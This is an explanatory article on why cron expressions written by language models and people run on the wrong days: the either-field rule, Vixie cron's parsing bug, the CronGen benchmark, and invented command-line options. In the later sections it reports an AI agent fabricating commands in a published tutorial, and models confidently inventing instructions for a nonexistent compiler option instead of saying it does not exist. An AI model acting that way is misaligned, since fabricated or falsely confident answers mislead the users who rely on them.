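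Asking makes more sense when the context suggests a scheduler other than Unix cron, or when a run on the wrong day could do damage, as with a job that deletes files or pays invoices. An agent with access to the machine can often check which scheduler is installed instead of asking.

Even the name of the dialect may not settle how weekdays are numbered. VMware describes the syntax of its Tanzu Scheduler as "Quartz cron", but its page numbers weekdays from 0 for Sunday and gives `0 18 ? * 5` as the example for 6 p.m. every Friday. A model that used Quartz's standard numbering would write 6 for Friday, and if VMware's page is right, the job would run on Saturday.

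## A valid line that runs ten times instead of once

A cron line can use the right weekday number, follow POSIX syntax and still run on the wrong days. Suppose a user wants a report at 09:00 on the first Monday of each month, and this time the model answers `0 9 1-7 * 1`. (Like `1#1`, this is a constructed example.) Most readers would take the line to mean 09:00 on the Monday that falls within the first seven days of the month, which in January 2027 is the 4th. Cron accepts the line without an error but runs the job ten times that month.

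### Either day field is enough

Under the either-field rule in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, a day has to match only one of the two day fields. It is natural to expect that it must match both, because the minute, hour and month fields each narrow a schedule.

| Condition | Matching days in January 2027 | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Date is 1 to 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 7 |
| Day is Monday | 4, 11, 18, 25 | 4 |
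| Both (what the user wanted) | 4 | 1 |
| Either (what cron does) | 1 to 7, 11, 18, 25 | 10 |

In 2027 the job would run 124 times instead of the 12 the user wanted. The timing also looks erratic. If the user installs the line on the afternoon of Monday, December 7, 2026, the job runs on the next three Mondays, like an ordinary weekly job, and then every day from January 1 to 7.

People made this mistake long before language models existed. *Cron - First Saturday of the month* (Schwartz, 1990), a message to a Usenet group, quotes an experiment by David Canzi, who had no access to cron's source code. On Thursday, August 9, Canzi scheduled four test jobs for the same minute. One matched only the date, one only the weekday, one both and one neither. All of them ran except the one that matched neither.

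Schwartz thought the rule was backwards. A user who wants a job to run on either of two conditions can write two lines, but adding lines can't make cron require both, so the user has to put a test inside the command.

Schwartz also asked how the month field fits in, and the POSIX text and the common programs still differ on this. In `0 0 1 7 1`, the 7 means July. POSIX matches "either the month and day of month, or the day of week", which taken literally means July 1 and every Monday of the year, or 53 runs in 2027. According to the manuals for Debian's cron and cronie, the month must always match, so the job runs only on July 1 and the Mondays in July, or five times that year.

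A user reported in 2005, in Red Hat Bugzilla's *Cron seems to ignore Day Of Month*, that a job meant for the first Sunday of the month ran every Sunday. Jason Vas Dias replied by quoting the manual's paragraph on the rule. The 2011 report about Sundays between the 15th and the 21st came from the same misunderstanding. A model that writes `0 9 1-7 * 1` is therefore repeating a common human error that probably appears many times in its training text.

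### A bug that makes the first Monday possible

Most cron programs on Linux and BSD have a way, by accident, to require a day to match both the day-of-month and day-of-week fields. Pekeler (2016) explains it with sets in *How a cron bug became the de-facto standard*. If both fields hold values, cron runs the job on the union of the two sets of days, which is every day that matches at least one field. If one field is an asterisk, cron uses the intersection, which is only the days that match both. An asterisk matches every day, so that intersection is just the set of days that match the other field.

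Vixie's cron checks only a field's first character, so, as Debian's manual admits, a longer field that merely starts with an asterisk also triggers the intersection. The line `0 9 */100,1-7 * 1` exploits this. In FreeBSD's parser it works as follows:

1. The parser finds an asterisk at the start of the day-of-month field and sets a flag.
2. It reads `*/100` as every hundredth date, starting from the 1st. No month has a 101st, so this adds only the 1st.
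3. It reads `1-7` and adds the other six dates, so *D* is the 1st to the 7th.
4. It reads the final `1` as Monday, so *W* is every Monday.

Because of the flag, cron requires both day fields to match, so in January 2027 the job runs only on the 4th. *Schedule Cronjob for the First Monday of Every Month, the Funky Way* (2022), a blog post from the monitoring service Healthchecks.io, presents this trick and a shorter one for the first Sunday, `0 0 1-7 * */7`. Its author tested both on a virtual machine with a sped-up clock.

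The same bug can remove runs that the user wanted, as in Debian's example of `0 0 */2 * sun`. Pekeler's example, `0 12 */2 * 0,6`, is meant to run at noon on every odd date and on every Saturday and Sunday. That would be 21 days in January 2027, but cron runs the job on only five. Replacing `*/2` with `1-31/2` selects the same dates without the leading asterisk, so the job runs on all 21 days. A model that applied the POSIX rule correctly but didn't account for the bug would get the original line wrong.

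Even the order of a list can matter. When the weekday field is set to Tuesday, the job runs only on Tuesdays if the day-of-month field is `*,10`, but every day if it is `10,*`.

Pekeler asked Paul Vixie about this privately. Vixie called it "certainly a bug" and blamed a parser that worked one character at a time and the later addition of steps such as `*/2`, which are not in POSIX. But Vixie agreed that the behavior should stay, since "fixing this would violate the principle of least astonishment" for the few users who unknowingly depend on it. Pekeler proposed describing it in the manual instead.

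Vixie had already called the rule for the two day fields bizarre in a source code comment, adding, "like many bizarre things, it's the standard". In FreeBSD's *Features of Vixie's cron*, a text file that comes with the program, he says he didn't invent it.

The manuals describe the exception differently. Cronie's *crontab(5)* applies the either-field rule when neither field contains an asterisk. By that wording, a job with the list `10,*` and Tuesday should run only on Tuesdays, but Pekeler found that cronie shares Vixie's first-character check, so the job should run every day. Debian's *crontab(5)* first applies the rule to any field that isn't simply an asterisk, which would give `*/100,1-7` ten runs, and only mentions the first-character check much later, under "Limitations". The Healthchecks.io post quotes a manual with the correct wording, "don't start with". A model could repeat either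 of the other wordings accurately and still predict the wrong days.

### Schedulers that combine the fields differently

The trick is risky outside Vixie's family, where other programs read even the plain line in several ways.

Two JavaScript libraries go by the name node-cron. One, installed as `cron`, follows the either-field rule. Version 3.1.7 applied that rule even to `*/100,1-7`, so the trick that gives one run on Linux gave ten there. The other, installed as `node-cron`, required both fields to match in January 2017, according to Lightrun's *Day of week vs Day of month*, a copy of a discussion between the library's developers. A user, bchelli, pointed out that this broke the crontab standard but liked it because `0 10 1-7 * 1` meant the first Monday. bchelli asked the maintainer to either document the difference or remove it, and the maintainer preferred to remove it. The discussion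 was later closed, but that doesn't show which rule the library follows now, so it's worth testing the installed version.

In Matthew Dillon's lightweight cron, dcron, a day-of-month number combined with a weekday means "the Nth such day in the month", and 6 means the last one, according to *crontab.1* (2011). The correct dcron line for the first Monday is therefore `0 9 1 * 1`. In Vixie's cron, that line runs on the 1st and on every Monday. Going by Dillon's manual, `0 9 1-7 * 1` runs every Monday in dcron, because the range covers the first Monday, the second and so on.

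Another cron program, micron, requires both fields to match unless the user selects Vixie's or Dillon's rule with a variable in the crontab. Its manual compares the three rules on one schedule, `0 11 1,4 * 1-3`. In January 2027 the job would run 13 times under Vixie's rule, six times under Dillon's and once under micron's default.

Amazon's EventBridge rejects cron expressions that specify both day-of-month and day-of-week, and requires a question mark in one of the two fields. *AWS EventBridge Cron Expression Generator*, a third-party help page, explains this requirement as a way to avoid ambiguity about whether both fields must match or either one is enough.

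| Scheduler | Reading of `0 9 1-7 * 1` | Runs in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Debian cron, FreeBSD cron, cronie | Either field matches | 10 |
| `cron` for JavaScript, 3.1.7 | Either field matches | 10 |
| `node-cron` for JavaScript, early 2017 | Both fields match | 1 |
| micron, default setting | Both fields match | 1 |
| Dillon's cron | Every Monday, by ordinal | 4 |
| EventBridge Scheduler | Error | 0 |

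### Two jobs for the first Saturday

In *Schedule Trigger*, a thread on the forum of the workflow tool n8n, a user describes scheduling a job for the first Saturday of each month with `0 9 1-7 * 6`. The user, on version 1.109.2, reported that the job had been "triggered randomly several times". The either-field rule produces those extra runs because it runs the job every day for the first week of the month and every Saturday after that. The user had read that n8n relies on "the standard node-cron library". That name could refer to either library, but the extra runs suggest that n8n uses the one that follows the either-field rule.

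To fix this, the user added code that runs after the trigger and stops the workflow if the date is too late in the month. A comment gives the limit as day 7, but the code also allows day 8. The code doesn't check the weekday, and a comment shows that it relies on the schedule to run only on Saturdays. If the user kept the original schedule, the job still runs on all of the first seven days of the month. If the user changed it to a plain weekly schedule, the job runs correctly in most months but runs twice in any month that begins on a Saturday. In 2027 that happens only in May, when the job would run on the 1st and the 8th.

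The other case involves a language model directly. *Possible problem with cron settings solving* describes a job in EspoCRM, a customer relations program, that was meant to run at ten past midnight on the first Saturday of the month but ran on Saturday, September 27, 2025. The user who reported it, arturkulik, suspected that the program was joining the two conditions on the day with "or". An EspoCRM developer, yuri, replied that EspoCRM uses an outside library for this and was unlikely to change the behavior, and added that "Quick ChatGPT told that it has to be OR."

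ChatGPT was right, but "it has to be AND" would have been just as short and believable, and it would have been correct for micron. The reply, as yuri reports it, doesn't show where the answer came from or which scheduler it was about. The first message from arturkulik already contained better evidence, because the job ran on the 27th, and a scheduler that required both fields to match could not have run it then.

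yuri also defended the description that EspoCRM generates for a schedule, on the grounds that "and" in ordinary language can mean a logical "or". That is true, and it makes explanations in English a poor check on this kind of line. "On days 1 to 7 and on Mondays" describes ten days in January 2027 to one reader and a single day to another. A model could give that explanation, and the user could agree with it, while the two meant different schedules.

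(arturkulik posted a solution along with the documentation of a PHP cron library, which supports `#`. There, `10 0 * * 6#1` should give the first Saturday.)

The same page can contain both right and wrong answers. The Tools Harbor page that recommends `0 9 1-7 * 1` as a "Unix trick" also warns that `0 9 1 * 1` doesn't mean the first Monday, because cron treats the two day fields as a logical "or". The warning is correct, and it means the page's own trick doesn't work. But further down, the page describes the trick as "guaranteed to be exactly one such day per month", and it presents both claims with equal confidence. The page may be machine-written, since one of its answers breaks off with "wait, that's not aligned" and then corrects itself.

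### How many run times to list

A list of upcoming run times quickly shows the mistake in `0 9 1-7 * 1`, if the list comes from the scheduler that will run the job. Any two consecutive entries are enough, because first Mondays are 28 or 35 days apart and this line never leaves more than seven days between runs.

Checking only the next scheduled run can mislead the user. On the evening of Sunday, January 3, 2027, the next run is Monday the 4th at 09:00, as the user wanted. Cronie includes a command, `cronnext`, that by default prints only the time of the next job, as a count of seconds since the start of 1970 (Migliori, *cronnext(1)*). That evening, on a machine set to UTC, it would print 1799053200 if this were the only job. The user would have to convert the number to a date, and would then see the time they expected.

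The same command can cover a whole month, and it can read a file that the user hasn't installed yet. With the line saved in a file called `draft`, this should list every run in January 2027:

`cronnext -f -t $(date +%s -d 2027-01-01) -q $(date +%s -d 2027-02-01) draft`

The options `-t` and `-q` set the start and end of the period, and `-f` lists all the jobs in it. The `date` commands convert the two dates into seconds.

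A user without such a command can test the scheduler itself. Pekeler suggests checking for the first-character bug with a temporary job that creates a file, with `*,*` in the day-of-month field and any day but today in the weekday field. If no file appears within a couple of minutes, cron required both fields to match and has the bug. The file would also be missing if cron weren't running, so a second job that should certainly run is a useful check.

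Some faults take much longer to show. With a weekly schedule and a limit of day 8, the n8n user's repair would, from December 2026 onward, run on December 5, January 2, February 6, March 6, April 3 and May 1, all first Saturdays. The first wrong run would be the seventh, on May 8. A list of runs from the scheduler wouldn't reveal the fault, however long the list was, because it would show only that the workflow starts every Saturday, not what the code does next.

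### Testing the date in the command

The more portable fix is the weekly line already suggested in place of `1#1`. Its schedule, `0 9 * * 1`, starts the command every Monday, and the command runs the report only if the day of the month is 7 or less. The schedule restricts only one of the two day fields, so it doesn't matter whether the program takes their union or their intersection. A list of run times will correctly show all four Mondays in January 2027, although the report runs only on the 4th.

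The *n*th occurrence of a weekday always falls between dates 7*n* − 6 and 7*n*, which set the limits of the test. The second falls on the 8th to the 14th, and the fourth on the 22nd to the 28th. The reverse arrangement also works. Debian's manual has an example for the second Saturday that runs on dates 8 to 14, leaves the weekday field as an asterisk, and checks for Saturday in the command.

Mixing the two arrangements brings the original fault back. O'Reilly's *Using date and cron to Run a Script on the Nth Day*, a recipe from *bash Cookbook*, gives this for the first Wednesday:

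`00 23 1-7 * Wed [ "$(date '+\%a')" == "Wed" ] && /path/to/command`

Both day fields hold values, so cron starts the command on the first seven days of the month and on every Wednesday. The test then stops it on every day except Wednesday, so in a shell that accepts `==`, the job runs every Wednesday. Replacing the `Wed` in the schedule with an asterisk would fix it.

That change would expose another mistake in the same recipe, which gives dates 22 to 27 for the fourth Saturday and 28 to 31 for the fifth Sunday. The fourth Saturday of August 2027 is the 28th, so the Saturday job would miss it. The job for fifth Sundays would run on 28 February 2027, which is a fourth Sunday.

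The second version of the example in Debian's manual, labeled "Same thing, efficient too", never works because it begins `0 4 * * * Sat`, with one asterisk too many. Cron reads the first five fields as four o'clock every morning and passes the rest to the shell, which looks for a program called `Sat`, fails to find it and stops. Cron usually mails errors to the user, so this failure would at least be visible to anyone who reads that mail.

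Cronie's manual includes the rule that percent signs in a command must be escaped with a backslash, but its example of a job that runs every 58 minutes contains `date +%s` without the backslash. By that rule, the job would stop with a syntax error.

Debian's manual recommends having the program check the date where possible. Percent signs need escaping only in the crontab line, so a script can contain `date +%d` unescaped, and the crontab needs only a weekly schedule and the script's name. The date test is also easier to check in a script. With GNU's version of `date`, a user can temporarily replace `date +%d` with `date -d 2027-01-11 +%d` and confirm that the script does nothing on a second Monday.

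## A benchmark of models writing cron expressions

CronGen, a benchmark that dbish published on GitHub in early 2026, measures how often models write incorrect cron expressions. The project is also called CronGPT, and its citation lists Diamond Bishop and Claude as authors. It contains 2,710 requests in English, each with a cron expression as the expected answer. Models are tested on 410 of these requests, and the rest are for training and tuning.

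dbish ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token. An answer counts as correct if its next ten run times match those of the expected expression, so `0,30 * * * *` passes where the expected answer is `*/30 * * * *`.

| Model | Correct | Valid syntax | Valid but wrong, of 410 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 100.0% | 50 |
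| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 98.3% | 77 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8% | 99.8% | 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 98.8% | 92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 72.4% | 98.3% | 106 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 50.7% | 96.8% | 189 |

The last column follows from the two before it. Qwen 2.5 7B is a small open model with about 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. dbish *fine-tuned* it, meaning trained it further on one task, with 1,895 of the benchmark's own examples. That took about ten minutes on one rented processor and cost $1.76 in total.

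A parser would have rejected 1 of GPT-4o's 87 wrong answers and 7 of Claude Sonnet 4's 84. Fine-tuning eliminated the original Qwen model's 13 invalid answers, so a parser would catch none of the 50 remaining errors. In one obvious error of this kind, GPT-4o-mini wrote `0 0 * * *`, which is midnight, for a job described as "Daily at noon".

dbish recommends always checking a model's output with a cron parser, and also showing users in words when the job will run. On these figures the parser does very little of the work.

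### Forty-two missed dates

The scores by difficulty have an odd dip in the middle.

| Difficulty | Example | Requests | Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | "Every Monday at 9 AM" | 173 | 99.4% | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Intermediate | "Weekdays at 8 AM and 5 PM" | 149 | 62.4% | 62.4% | 84.6% |
| Advanced | "Twice daily at 6 AM and 6 PM on the 1st and 15th" | 55 | 78.2% | 81.8% | 87.3% |
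| Edge cases | "Biweekly" | 33 | 54.5% | 51.5% | 45.5% |

dbish suggests that GPT-4o did better on advanced requests than on intermediate ones because it handles explicit complexity better than implicit combinations. A second breakdown, by kind of request, points to something else. On 72 date-based requests, such as "on the 15th of each month", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku all scored exactly 41.7%, which is 30 right and 42 wrong.

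The tie is surprising because the four models differ in strength, with scores from 52.0% to 68.0% on requests that combine several conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 also got all 82 day-of-week requests right, so it probably doesn't have trouble putting a 15 in the day-of-month field.

The models probably fail because the expected answers follow a convention that isn't in the requests. For example, "On the 15th of each month" gives no hour. If the expected answer uses 9 a.m. and the models use midnight, they all fail on the same requests, while a model trained on examples with the same convention learns it. The fine-tuned Qwen model got 68 of the 72 right. dbish comes close to this explanation, writing that the category "has a specific format that fine-tuning captures perfectly", but also credits the model with mastery of dates. Stray text around the answers can't be the cause, since only one of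 GPT-4o's 410 answers failed to parse.

The missing detail may be the hour, but this is a guess. Scores for each of the five fields would help settle it, but the published ones are wrong because of a bug in how the program calculated them. dbish found the bug and fixed the code, but left the old result files in place.

The ranking depends on this convention, whatever it is. On the other 338 requests, Claude Sonnet 4 got 296 right (87.6%), GPT-4o got 293 (86.7%) and the fine-tuned Qwen model got 292 (86.4%). The Qwen model's whole lead comes from the date requests, which also account for much of the dip on intermediate requests. Claude Sonnet 4 made 13 mistakes on basic and advanced requests, so at least 29 of its 42 date errors were among its 56 intermediate errors.

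A model that knew cron perfectly but couldn't guess the convention would score at most 89.8% on this test.

### Why ten runs are too few

One listed example is "Every 15 minutes during work hours", with the expected answer `*/15 9-17 * * *`, which includes weekends. In the introduction to the same page, "business hours" becomes `*/15 9-17 * * 1-5`, which excludes them. Most people would probably want the weekday schedule for either phrase.

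The scoring often gives the two lines the same result. Within a working day, ten runs of a job scheduled every 15 minutes span at most two and a half hours. If the comparison starts on a Tuesday at 10:00, both lines give the same ten times, so either answer passes. The lists differ only if the comparison starts between 15:30 on Friday, when fewer than ten runs remain before the weekend, and 17:45 on Sunday. For the other 70% of the week, the comparison doesn't detect a missing or unwanted weekday limit.

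dbish doesn't state the moment from which the program counts. If it is the moment of the test, the same answer can pass on Tuesday and fail on Friday night. The name of one GPT-4o result file contains the time 22:31 on January 30, 2026, which was a Friday.

Schedules that run less often have the same problem over a longer period. For "every Tuesday at 3am except December", the correct line is `0 3 * 1-11 2`. Ten Tuesdays from late January reach only into April, so an answer that left out the December exception would pass. Comparing a full year of runs would catch both errors, and a computer can list those runs quickly.

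Another expected answer is arguable in itself. For "Every 20 minutes on weekdays, but only from 9-5", dbish expects `*/20 9-17 * * 1-5`, which also runs at 17:20 and 17:40. A model that wrote `9-16` would stop at 16:40, which fits the request at least as well. (To include 17:00 and nothing after it, a user needs a second line.)

Unstated conventions lower the scores and the short comparison raises them, so Claude Sonnet 4's score of 79.5% is a poor guide to how often a user would have got the wrong schedule, and could be too high or too low. The gap between valid and correct answers is more reliable evidence. Even if all 42 date errors are faults in the expected answers, GPT-4o still has 45 wrong answers, and a parser would catch at most one of them.

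### Later tests

Newer models have replaced all the large models tested in CronGen, but the other 2026 cron tests covered here evaluate small specialized models, whose developers also wrote the tests.

impalasys' *Cronformer* has 6.3 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of Qwen's, and does not generate text at all. It predicts the content of the five fields directly. Its makers report 99.6% on their largest set of test requests. This can't mean that it understands schedules better than GPT-4o did. It mostly shows how far a score depends on who writes the questions. One of its two listed errors on that set is "every 30 minutes from 9 to 5 on Monday through Friday", which raises the same question about five o'clock. impalasys also warns that the model can write lines with valid syntax and the wrong meaning.

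In *cron-mini*, Shpigford describes a text-generating model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 91 test requests, 87 of its cron lines were valid and 73 matched the expected line exactly. Some of the other 14 valid lines may also be correct but written differently, because the test compares strings, not the times when the jobs would run.

For current large models, the nearest comparison is with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Like a cron line, a query can be valid and still give the wrong result. Sarı's *AIM-Text-to-SQL Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, tested 83 models. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with 444 of 506 queries (about 88%) returning the expected result. Small differences between models mean little because they did not all face the same questions. Sarı also left out expected answers already flagged as broken, which CronGen could do too.

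SQL queries can be far more complicated than cron's five fields, so the best current models probably make fewer mistakes on cron than on SQL. Measuring how many fewer would require a new test with better expected answers.

### Every other Tuesday

Cron can't run a job every other Tuesday from its schedule fields alone, because it doesn't count earlier runs. The fields repeat every month or every year, and neither contains a whole number of fortnights. Quartz's *How-To* says that a cron-style trigger won't work for a job every two weeks, or even every two days, and offers two other kinds of trigger that count intervals from a start date.

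All the models in CronGen answered the request anyway. dbish lists two of the results, `0 0 * * 2` and `0 0 1,15 * 2`. The first runs every Tuesday. The second looks cleverer but is worse, because under the either-field rule it would run six times in January 2027, when the user wanted two.

The benchmark gave the models no reason to decline. dbish verified all the expected answers with croniter, a Python library that parses cron expressions, so every expected answer is a cron line. A model that replied "cron can't do this" would have lost the point and lowered its share of valid answers. The test shows that the models will produce a line when the scoring requires one. It doesn't show whether they would have warned a user in an ordinary conversation, though models rarely decline there either.

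"Biweekly" caused more confusion, since it can mean twice a week or once every two weeks. dbish expected the 1st and 15th of each month. Claude Sonnet 4 chose Mondays and Thursdays, and GPT-4o wrote `0 0 */14 * *`. The page describes GPT-4o's line as "Every 14 days" and calls all three readings defensible. That description is wrong because the line runs on the 1st, 15th and 29th, and the next run on the 1st is usually only two or three days after the 29th. In 2027 the line would run 35 times, while a job that ran every 14 days would run 26 times.

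People also publish this kind of mistake. In *Scheduled cron jobs for Workflows*, a post from the app-development company Expo, Samp (2025) labels `0 9 1-7,15-21 * 1` as running every two weeks on Monday. Under the either-field rule, it would run 16 times in January 2027. Even if a scheduler required both fields to match, there would be a three-week gap between the runs on March 15 and April 5 that year.

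Shpigford's model gives a better answer for "every other Monday". It writes the line for every Monday and adds a note that cron can't express the request, though the note helps only if the user reads it. The model is less reliable when both the day-of-month and day-of-week fields are restricted. It writes lines for schedulers that require both to match, described on its page as the "more common" reading, but the usual cron programs on Linux and BSD run the job when either matches.

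Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes a similar approach to shorter intervals. Claude turns a request such as "every 2 hours" into a cron expression for a built-in scheduler. If a single cron expression can't space the runs evenly, as with 7 or 90 minutes, Claude rounds to an interval that works and tells the user what it chose. (`*/7` in the minute field would run at 56 minutes past the hour and again four minutes later.) The program also displays the next run time. The documentation describes the design but doesn't measure how well it works.

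To get every other Tuesday on an ordinary Linux machine, a user can schedule the job weekly and test the week in the command. Shpigford suggests checking the week of the year, but that goes wrong when a year has 53 weeks, as 2026 does under the international standard for numbering weeks. A job for odd weeks would run on Tuesday, December 29, in week 53, and again on January 5, in week 1. Counting weeks from a fixed date avoids this:

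`0 9 * * 2 [ $(( $(date +\%s) / 604800 & 1 )) -eq 0 ] && /usr/local/bin/report`

The `date` command prints the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Dividing that by 604,800, the number of seconds in a week, gives the number of whole weeks, and `& 1` yields 0 if that number is even. The report runs on December 22, January 5 and January 19. Changing the final 0 to 1 selects the Tuesdays in between.

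### "Every 7 days" in a training set

A public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and training data, shows how a model could learn such mistakes. It pairs short requests with cron expressions. Many of the requests were made from templates, and a language model wrote some in styles such as "polite" or "hurried". Each pair's instruction allows only a five-field cron expression or the word INVALID as a reply.

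For the request "every 7 days", the dataset gives `0 0 */7 * *`. The count restarts on the 1st of each month, so the job runs on the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th, then again on the 1st of the next month.

| Run in 2027 | Weekday | Days since the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| January 22 | Friday | 7 |
| January 29 | Friday | 7 |
| February 1 | Monday | 3 |
| February 8 | Monday | 7 |

The job would run 59 times in 2027, while a weekly job would run 52 or 53 times. Even a careful user can miss the fault. On January 31, a list of the next nine runs would show nine Mondays in a row, because February 2027 has exactly four weeks. The tenth run is on Thursday, April 1.

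INVALID would also be the wrong answer here, because cron can run a job every seven days if the expression names a fixed weekday, as in `0 0 * * 1`. The dataset needed a rule for choosing the weekday, but its template seems to have put the number from the request after `*/` instead.

That shortcut is probably tempting because it works in other fields. `*/15` in the minute field runs every 15 minutes because 60 is a multiple of 15, and `*/6` in the hour field runs every six hours because 24 is a multiple of 6. Months have 28 to 31 days, so any step greater than one in the day-of-month field produces uneven intervals at some point in the year.

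A model fine-tuned on this pair becomes more likely to write `*/7` after "every 7 days", and the habit may well carry over to "every 10 days", which cron can't express. Including INVALID in the examples doesn't prevent this if it is attached to the wrong requests, such as "what is the history of the internet?". Examples like that teach a model to write INVALID for requests that aren't about scheduling, rather than for schedules cron can't express.

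A test made from the same templates would not reveal the damage, because it would count `*/7` as correct and the model's score would rise for writing it. CronGen's date requests carry the same risk, since the fine-tuned model's gain there may come largely from learning one author's preferred answers.

It isn't clear that any widely used model was trained on this dataset. The same account has published a 360-million-parameter cron model but doesn't name its training data. The underlying belief is common, though. Another dataset on the site, for translating cron expressions into English, describes `*/4` in the day-of-month field as "every 4 days".

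### GitHub's fuzzy schedules

A program can also translate the request without a model. GitHub has such a program for its Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents on code projects. A user writes `daily around 14:00` or `weekly on monday`, and the program produces the cron line.

The purpose that GitHub's *Fuzzy Schedule Time Syntax Specification* gives is to prevent spikes in server load, not to prevent wrong schedules. Developers who write cron lines by hand tend to choose midnight or the full hour, so thousands of jobs start at once. The program spreads them out. For `daily around 14:00` it works roughly like this:

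1. It combines the name of the project and the path of the workflow's file into one string and computes a *hash* of it, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same string.
2. It divides the hash by 120 and keeps the remainder, 73 in GitHub's example.
3. It subtracts 60, which leaves 13, and adds that many minutes to 14:00.
4. It moves the result away from busy minutes, such as those near the full hour.

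The example ends with `13 14 * * *`, or 14:13. By the rules for step 4 in the same document, it should be 14:19, because the program has to avoid minutes 12 to 18 between 14:00 and 18:59. Version 1.2.0 added those rules, and the example apparently wasn't updated.

The syntax accepts only a small set of phrases, and many mistakes produce visible errors. `weekly on mondey` produces an error that suggests the right spelling, and `monthly` produces one that lists the valid keywords. The specification forbids the program from silently using a default schedule. A model that wrote `weekly on monday` instead of five fields would also avoid errors in the weekday number.

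The program still translates the valid phrase `bi-weekly` into the wrong line. The specification requires such a job to run once every 14 days, but it has the program write `*/14` in the day-of-month field, as GPT-4o did. GitHub's user guide, *Schedule Syntax*, also states the 14-day interval and gives `43 5 */14 * *` as an example. For `tri-weekly`, which should mean every 21 days, the program writes `*/21`. That runs on the 1st and 22nd of every month, 24 times a year instead of 17 or 18.

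GitHub evidently knows about the problem in the hour field, because the program rejects `every 5h`, since 24 is not a multiple of 5, and lists the intervals that work. It has no such rule for days. The tests in the specification check that `bi-weekly` parses, that its time of day falls in a quiet period and that the step has valid syntax, but not that consecutive runs are 14 days apart.

A fixed program has one advantage over a model here. It makes the same mistake every time, so one correction to the code would fix `bi-weekly` for everyone who compiles a workflow afterwards. Stephen's *We Made Cron Speak Plain English, Then Open-Sourced It* presents cron-naturally, another translator that works without a model and also shows the next run times.

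## Command-line options that do not exist

An *option* is a word that starts with a hyphen and changes what a command does, such as `-n` or `--quiet`. Most programs reject options they don't recognize, so if a model invents one, the command usually fails visibly when someone runs it. Most wrong cron expressions, by contrast, are still valid, because their fields hold numbers and almost any combination of numbers means something.

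### Borrowed names

Options are easy to invent because programs share naming habits. The GNU version of the text editing program `sed` accepts `--quiet` and `--silent` as equivalent options, according to GNU's *Command-Line Options*. Other programs accept only one of these, or neither. Single-letter options overlap even more. Among the security tools collected in *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026), `-f` can stand for `--file` or `--format`, and `-d` for a domain or a destination address.

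Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 8,504 requests and commands for 1,642 tools in Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing. They gave the model Qwen3-Max each tool's documentation and told it to write the commands using only documented options. When they first inspected the commands, more than half contained invented or misspelled options, such as `--silent` for a tool whose option is `--silence`. They then removed the bad commands by checking the set against the documentation, running commands on an isolated system and reviewing doubtful cases by hand.

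When they tested other models on the cleaned set, four mistakes kept recurring. Models ran the long and short forms of an option together (`--domain/-d`), turned ordinary arguments into options, made up long names for tools that have only short ones, and confused singular and plural, as in `--symlink` for `--symlinks`. (The last mistake can be harmless, since many programs accept any unambiguous abbreviation of a long option.)

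The strongest models in the study received only the request, with no documentation.

| Score on answered requests | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right program | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| Options | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Other arguments | 71.5% | 68.6% |
| Whole command exactly right | 61.8% | 59.9% |

A command in the last row can count as wrong even if it invents no option, for example because it leaves one out or uses a different program that might do the job. The row therefore doesn't show that these models invent an option in four commands out of ten. Both models lost most on other arguments, such as file names and addresses. The options score penalizes missing options as well as surplus ones, so it doesn't measure how often the models invent options either.

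Sometimes the user supplies the nonexistent option. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, asked 17 open-weight models to compile a program with `-Zsecure-runtime`, an option that the Rust compiler doesn't have. Sixteen answered as if it existed. One of them, gpt-oss 120B, said that the option was unstable and needed a "nightly" build of the compiler, then added installation commands and a troubleshooting table. This is true of real options that begin with `-Z`, which makes the answer more convincing. A user who followed the instructions would install the nightly compiler, which would then reject the option.

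In that study, 66% of the hallucinated answers carried no warning, counting both the impossible requests and the matched solvable ones. The study included no closed models, so the figure may not apply to the best current models.

### Foglift's tutorial

An invented command can stay online for weeks if nobody tries it. *Every CLI Command in Our Own Blog Post Was Fabricated*, by Watson Foglift, describes a case at Foglift, a company that audits websites for AI search engines. An AI agent wrote a tutorial of about 3,500 words on the company's own command-line program, and Watson Foglift reviewed it lightly before it went online. Weeks later, a routine test of the program included the tutorial's commands, and the first one failed with the message "unknown command".

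| In the tutorial | In the real program |
|---|---|
| `npx foglift auth` | No `auth` command; users set a key in an environment variable |
| `npx foglift geo <url>` | No `geo` command; the real one is `foglift scan <url>` |
| `npx foglift audit --depth=deep --wait` | No `audit` command, and neither option exists |
| `npm install -g @foglift/mcp-server` | No such package |

The invented commands resemble real ones in better-known programs. GitHub's command-line program, for example, has `gh auth`. The page also contained a machine-readable list of questions and answers for search engines, which repeated some of the false commands and added another false package name. Correcting only the visible text would have left these errors where other AI systems could pick them up.

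This is one firm's report about itself, in a post that also advertises its product. The counts also vary. The post mentions three nonexistent commands at the start and six fabrications later, while Watson Foglift, in *How to Catch Hallucinated CLI Commands in AI-Assisted Tutorials*, counts four snippets and one package. The two posts credit the same published error rate to different conferences. The table is better evidence than the counts because anyone can compare it with the program, but it only gives examples of such errors and doesn't show how common they are.

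Watson Foglift's remedy is to run every command before publishing it. Reading the output of `--help` would also expose a nonexistent option, and it is safer for commands that delete or overwrite files. But running a command can reveal problems that `--help` would not. `foglift scan prompts list` exists, but it failed with a valid key because of a bug on the company's server.

### Checking a command before it runs

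Althoubi tested whether a program could do this checking before an agent's command takes effect. The benchmark has 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 are valid and come from the tldr pages, a collection of short examples that volunteers maintain. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by mutation, which means altering commands to make them invalid. These are divided equally among four kinds of error: a program that doesn't exist, broken shell syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option.

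The checker works in three steps:

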